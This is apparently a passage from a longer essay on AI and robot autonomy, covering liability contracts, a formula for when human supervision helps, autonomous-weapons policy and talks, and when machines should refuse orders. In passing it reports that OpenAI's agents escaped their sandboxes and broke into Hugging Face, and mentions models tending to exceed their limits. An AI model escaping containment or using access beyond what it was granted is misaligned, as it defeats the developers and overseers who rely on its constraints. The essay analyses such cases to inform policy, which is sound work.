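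While senators try to put liability on developers, some contracts shift it to customers. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can leave the clinic whose patient received penicillin without a claim against the provider, even if the fault was in the model. They cannot bind people who never agreed to them, so the patient could still sue both the provider and the clinic. Nor do they affect OpenAI's responsibility for a test it ran itself.

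It is reasonable to hold the clinic responsible for what it controls, such as giving an agent permission to delete records when the agent only needed to flag duplicates. It is much less reasonable to make the clinic pay for a model's tendency to exceed its limits, since only the provider can retrain it. A small clinic probably cannot negotiate better terms, and its insurer may not know how to price the risk. The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the American scheme for nuclear power, but noted that different companies' systems may share weaknesses. One fault could then produce claims from thousands of clinics at once.

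## How much autonomy a machine should be allowed

Contracts and insurance determine who pays after a machine does harm, but someone must first decide whether to let the machine work unsupervised. Regulators could judge each machine on its merits, or they could ban some kinds of autonomy altogether, as campaigners want them to do for weapons.

### Four machines compared

Five considerations bear most on removing continuous supervision:

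- how severe the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it;
- how much time a person would have to intervene;
- how well the machine performs when someone measures it;
- how reliably it recognises what it cannot handle;
- whether the people at risk agreed to it.

They give different answers for a robot that moves shelves inside a fenced part of a warehouse, a robotaxi, a robot that operates on patients and a weapon that picks its own targets:

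| | Warehouse robot | Robotaxi | Surgical robot | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mostly damaged stock | Injury or death | Injury or death | Death, perhaps of many people |
| Time to intervene | Plenty, since it can stop | Often under a second | Seconds to minutes | Seconds against a missile, longer for a circling drone |
| Measured competence | High, in a simple setting | Fewer crashes than human drivers where it works | Little evidence for robots that operate alone | Hard to measure, because enemies adapt |
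| Recognising its limits | Easy, since anything unexpected means stop | Good but uneven | Largely untested | Enemies try to deceive it |
| Agreement | Staff, up to a point | Passengers, but not pedestrians | The patient | Not the civilians nearby |

The warehouse robot doesn't need a supervisor, because the worst result of an unnecessary stop is a late parcel. If the company takes down the fence so that robots and staff share the aisles, the robot starts to resemble the hospital's linen robot, and the company needs much better evidence that it is safe without supervision. The staff's agreement should count for little, since most of them could not refuse to work alongside the robots and keep their jobs.

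A person watching a robotaxi could rarely act in time to prevent a collision, so the choice is often between an unwatched car, a slower car and no car. Waymo's crash record supports using the unwatched car in the cities where the company has measured it, but not around stopped school buses.

Surgeons control most surgical robots directly, but researchers are trying to automate them. In 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight sets of pig organs without a person steering it. Eight successes in eight attempts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%. A patient could agree to that risk but would have little reason to, because a surgeon is normally in the room and can often take over before bleeding becomes dangerous. In a remote clinic with no surgeon,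 the alternative might be no operation at all, so an unsupervised robot with a modest record could be the patient's best chance.

The weapon does badly on almost every count. Supervision as needed also works worst where such weapons would be most useful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), their supporters expect them to operate where communications are poor or jammed, and a drone there may be unable to ask a person for help.

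A machine can make up for some lack of skill by detecting when it is likely to fail and calling for help. Suppose it would get one task in 1,000 dangerously wrong, but it calls for help in 99 of every 100 such cases and the person always answers correctly. It then makes one dangerous error in 100,000 tasks, which is as safe as a machine that errs that rarely without ever asking for help. A patient's consent can make a risk fairer, but it doesn't make the robot safer.

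### The value of a supervisor

A supervisor can also cause harm, for example by grabbing the wheel of a car that was about to steer safely round a cyclist. Suppose that a machine makes *e* dangerous errors per task and that a supervisor catches a share *c* of them. Suppose also that the supervisor turns a task that would have gone well into a harmful one at a rate of *o* per task. Without the supervisor, the rate of harm is *e*. With the supervisor, it is

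(1 − c) × e + o

So supervision reduces harm only if

c × e > o

If the machine errs once in 10,000 tasks and the supervisor catches 60% of the errors, supervision makes matters worse once *o* passes 0.6 in 10,000. Over a million tasks, the totals look like this:

| Harmful interventions per 10,000 tasks | Machine errors that get through | Harm from interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 100 | 0 | 100 |
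| 0.3 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 90 | 130 |

A supervisor who makes a machine safer can start to do more harm than good as the machine improves. If *o*, the rate at which the supervisor causes harmful errors, is 0.3 in 10,000, the supervisor causes 30 in a million tasks and prevents 60. If engineers then cut the machine's error rate to one in 100,000, the same supervisor still causes 30 but prevents only six. The share of errors the supervisor catches, *c*, would probably fall too, because rarer failures are harder to notice.

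Staff who are called on only when the software flags a task might catch 40% of errors, where a continuous watcher would catch 60%. But they would also leave alone most of the tasks that are going well, which might reduce *o* from 0.3 to 0.05 in 10,000. The total would then be 65 harmful events in a million tasks, slightly better than the 70 under continuous supervision. If the staff caught only 30% of errors, the total would be 75, and continuous supervision would be better.

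Companies rarely publish a figure for *o*, which is hard to measure because someone has to work out what the machine would have done if left alone. Engineers can estimate this by replaying an intervention in simulation without the human's input. The remote worker's "No" on East Oltorf Street counts towards *o* only if the Waymo would otherwise have stayed where it was.

### What the formula leaves out

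The formula counts every harmful event equally. If the machine's errors cause broken bones and the supervisor's cause only bruises, the events on each side need to be weighted by severity. A supervisor who causes more accidents than he prevents may then still be worth employing, because the ones he prevents are more serious.

Omitting rare catastrophes is more serious because a trial can miss them completely. Suppose the software running a chemical plant makes ordinary errors at the rate above, each injuring one person, and once in ten million tasks makes an error that would kill 1,000 people. The catastrophic errors add 100 expected deaths per million tasks, but a trial of a million tasks has a 90% chance of containing none of them. With *o* at 0.8 in 10,000, the plant's operator would then appear to cause 20 more injuries than he prevents. If he would notice nine in ten of the catastrophic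 errors, removing him would add 90 expected deaths per million tasks.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Another officer might have decided otherwise, and nobody can reliably estimate *c* for such rare events. A low measured error rate is a poor reason to remove the last person who could object when the worst outcome is bad enough.

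The formula also treats each task separately, but machines that run the same software share its faults. Suppose a bad update would make 1,000 robots each injure someone on the same day. Supervisors who catch 60% of errors one at a time would prevent 600 injuries. A person watching the whole fleet who recognises the pattern after three injuries and stops every robot would prevent 997. So a company may need someone to watch the fleet even when no single machine needs a supervisor. That person's mistakes would also affect more people, since stopping the fleet by mistake could strand every robotaxi in a city.

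### A ban on fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would set a fixed limit on autonomy rather than weigh each case. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control to an AI agent. They would accept semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, but rule out fully autonomous ones, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

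The claim that more autonomy means more risk is too strong for machines in general, because it is false whenever *o* is greater than *c* × *e*. It is more persuasive for agents. A robotaxi can steer, brake and accelerate, so engineers know roughly what to test. But nobody can list what an agent might do once it writes its own tools, so nobody can measure *e* with any confidence or use it to argue that the agent is safer than a person. The definition also excludes most other machines. For example, a driverless car with fixed software on mapped streets is not fully autonomous under this definition, even if nobody watches it.

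A ban on fully autonomous agents would be difficult to enforce. OpenAI never meant its agents to leave their sandboxes, so on paper they had predefined constraints. Whether an agent is fully autonomous depends on how well its constraints hold, and its developer may discover that only when they fail. A useful ban would therefore require developers to show, before running an agent, that it cannot break out, not just describe its limits.

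### Human judgement over force

Governments have spent 13 years discussing a similar line for weapons. The Pentagon's current policy, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent.

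The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive does not ban these weapons. It requires human judgement, but a person need not approve each shot. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds within ten square kilometres over the next two hours may have exercised enough judgement before launch, even if nobody sees the targets it chooses. If a weapon cannot keep to the limits its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator, which is a military version of supervision as needed. The directive excludes cyber weapons, so it would not cover a military version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

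American policy is moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine to say that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That is hard to reconcile with a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the spending watchdog of Congress. It asked officials on ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's own guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of those projects were at an early stage, but decisions about monitoring should be made early.

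On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did so in time. On 10 June a Senate committee approved a draft law that would spell out what human judgement requires. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version is looser and leaves more to the Pentagon.

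The Senate's list is better than the directive's wording because a tester can check each item. It is also stricter than it looks, since a weapon that its operator must be able to stop needs a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam.

#### The talks in Geneva

International rules are further off. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, decide by consensus. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. That was some progress, since Tan (2026) had warned in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that no one could agree on what the term means.

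The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The parties settled for two more years of talks without deciding whether any rules would be binding. Ukraine, where both sides in the war rely heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

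Some observers now suggest negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the existing talks. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three countries would still put pressure on manufacturers and allies, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

Supporters of limiting autonomy in weapons describe the limit differently. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, forty-two states have called for "meaningful human control", while NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Control suggests that someone can still change what a weapon does after launch, whereas judgement can end at launch.

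#### Whether a weapon could be more careful than a soldier

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability. It calls for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued, by contrast, that a robot might obey the laws of war better than a frightened soldier because it does not have to shoot first to protect itself.

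Human approval does not guarantee safety. In March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system classified it as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to decide and trusted the classification, as people under pressure tend to.

But Arkin's case depends on evidence that nobody has published. No army has a record of its weapons distinguishing civilians from fighters that compares with Waymo's record on public roads, and a record from one war might not hold in the next, because enemies adapt. Without that evidence, a firm rule that a person must choose the target seems right for weapons aimed at people. The rule is less convincing for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because the target is an object, the sailors on board would die if the crew had to approve each shot, and an officer can decide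 in advance when to switch the gun on.

### A duty to use the safer machine

Where good evidence does exist, insisting on human control can lead to more deaths. In the supervision example, a rule that kept a supervisor with an *o* of 0.9 in 10,000 would cause 30 extra injuries in every million tasks. Delay can have a similar effect. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used computer models to compare two policies for automated cars. One allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were nearly perfect. In many of their scenarios, waiting led to hundreds of thousands more American deaths over several decades.

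The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard went further in the same year, arguing that once driverless vehicles are safer for other people than human drivers are, it should be illegal for people to drive. On their view, a sober person who drove then would be doing much the same as a drunk driver, who is not allowed to impose extra risk on strangers for her own convenience.

Several objections to such a duty have force:

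- **The evidence is local.** A good record in Phoenix says little about an icy road in Minnesota.
- **People lose skills.** If nobody drives, few people can take over when a power cut or a faulty update stops the fleet.
- **People value doing some things themselves.** This counts for something when the danger is mostly to themselves, as on a private track, but for much less on a street full of pedestrians.
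- **The victims change.** A machine that halves deaths may kill some people who would have been safe with a human driver, and they can fairly ask why.

On its own, the last objection would count against nearly every safety measure, because nearly all of them change who gets hurt. Airbags, for example, have killed a few people who would have survived without them. The objection is stronger when the victims follow a pattern, as in Koopman and Widen's example of the children at the school bus.

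The duty to use a safer machine is most convincing for institutions that choose on other people's behalf. A patient cannot compare two ways of calculating her drug dose, so a hospital that keeps the more dangerous one out of habit is failing her. The case for making private drivers stop driving is weaker while the evidence remains local and many places have no robotaxis. In both cases, a duty to use a machine is different from a duty to leave it unsupervised. The hospital can adopt the safer software and still have a pharmacist check unusual doses, as long as the pharmacist's interventions do more good than harm.

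### Refusing an order

A driver who obeys her manager's order to speed past a school is careless. If the law judges a machine by the same standard, as the attributed duty requires, the machine must sometimes refuse an order too. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) works through ten examples. A robot guide dog stays put when its blind owner tells it to go, because a car is running the red light. A nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient may be having a cardiac arrest. A robotaxi will not make an illegal U-turn, even for a passenger trying to reach a hospital. Another robot refuses to bring its alcoholic owner a beer.

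Refusing is easy to program, since a machine that ignores everyone refuses everything. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a responsible machine must also give reasons that the user can challenge, and must let people overrule it in some cases, because machines make mistakes too. Their rules depend on why it refused:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
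| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has more important work, or another machine should do it | In an emergency |

To overrule a refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and accept liability for what follows. If the machine refused on legal or ethical grounds, she must also answer its reasons in a dialogue.

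The distinction between danger to the user and danger to others is sound. A surgeon may accept a risk to her own hands, but not on behalf of a nurse standing next to the robot. The guide dog shows that even this rule is hard to apply. Slavkovik and colleagues first say that the dog's owner should not be able to overrule it, because obeying him would lead to serious harm, but their table lets users accept danger to themselves. Perhaps the owner should be able to overrule the dog only if he knows about the danger, since he cannot accept a risk he is unaware of.

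Letting users overrule a refusal to break the law is harder to defend. Laws against U-turns mostly protect other road users, so the passenger's order is illegal because it endangers others, and the two rows of the table conflict. In another of the ten examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords. If the table is read literally, a fraudster could override that refusal by accepting liability.

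Accepting liability does little for the person at risk. A passenger with no savings can tap a screen to accept liability for a pedestrian's broken spine, but this does not make the pedestrian safer, and the passenger cannot pay compensation. A manufacturer might welcome the arrangement because it could then blame the passenger.

A better rule would depend on whom the refusal protects. If it protects only the user, and she understands the danger, she should be able to overrule it. If it protects other people, the decision should belong to someone responsible for their safety, such as a firefighter at the scene or a trained member of the remote staff. The passenger on the way to hospital could speak to that person, who might see that the road is clear, suggest another route or send an ambulance. Remote staff can be wrong too, so the machine should record who overruled it and why.

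A machine should sometimes refuse a request to hand over control. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a car that will not let people drive at night if too many accidents have followed when they took over. Its designers are applying the supervision formula and have concluded from experience that *o* is too high. The refusal is reasonable if the evidence is good and the car can continue safely by itself. But if a sensor has failed or the car is heading for a closed road, the driver needs a way to take control regardless of the accident statistics.

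Refusal matters most for weapons. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and an army that replaces them with machines loses that protection unless the machines can refuse too. An officer should not be able to override a refusal by accepting liability, because the prisoners would still be dead. Suppliers may find it hard to build in such refusals on their own. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The White House memorandum now directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. The government would then have to write the refusals into its own specifications, and Congress could require them by law, as the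 Senate draft would for nuclear launches.
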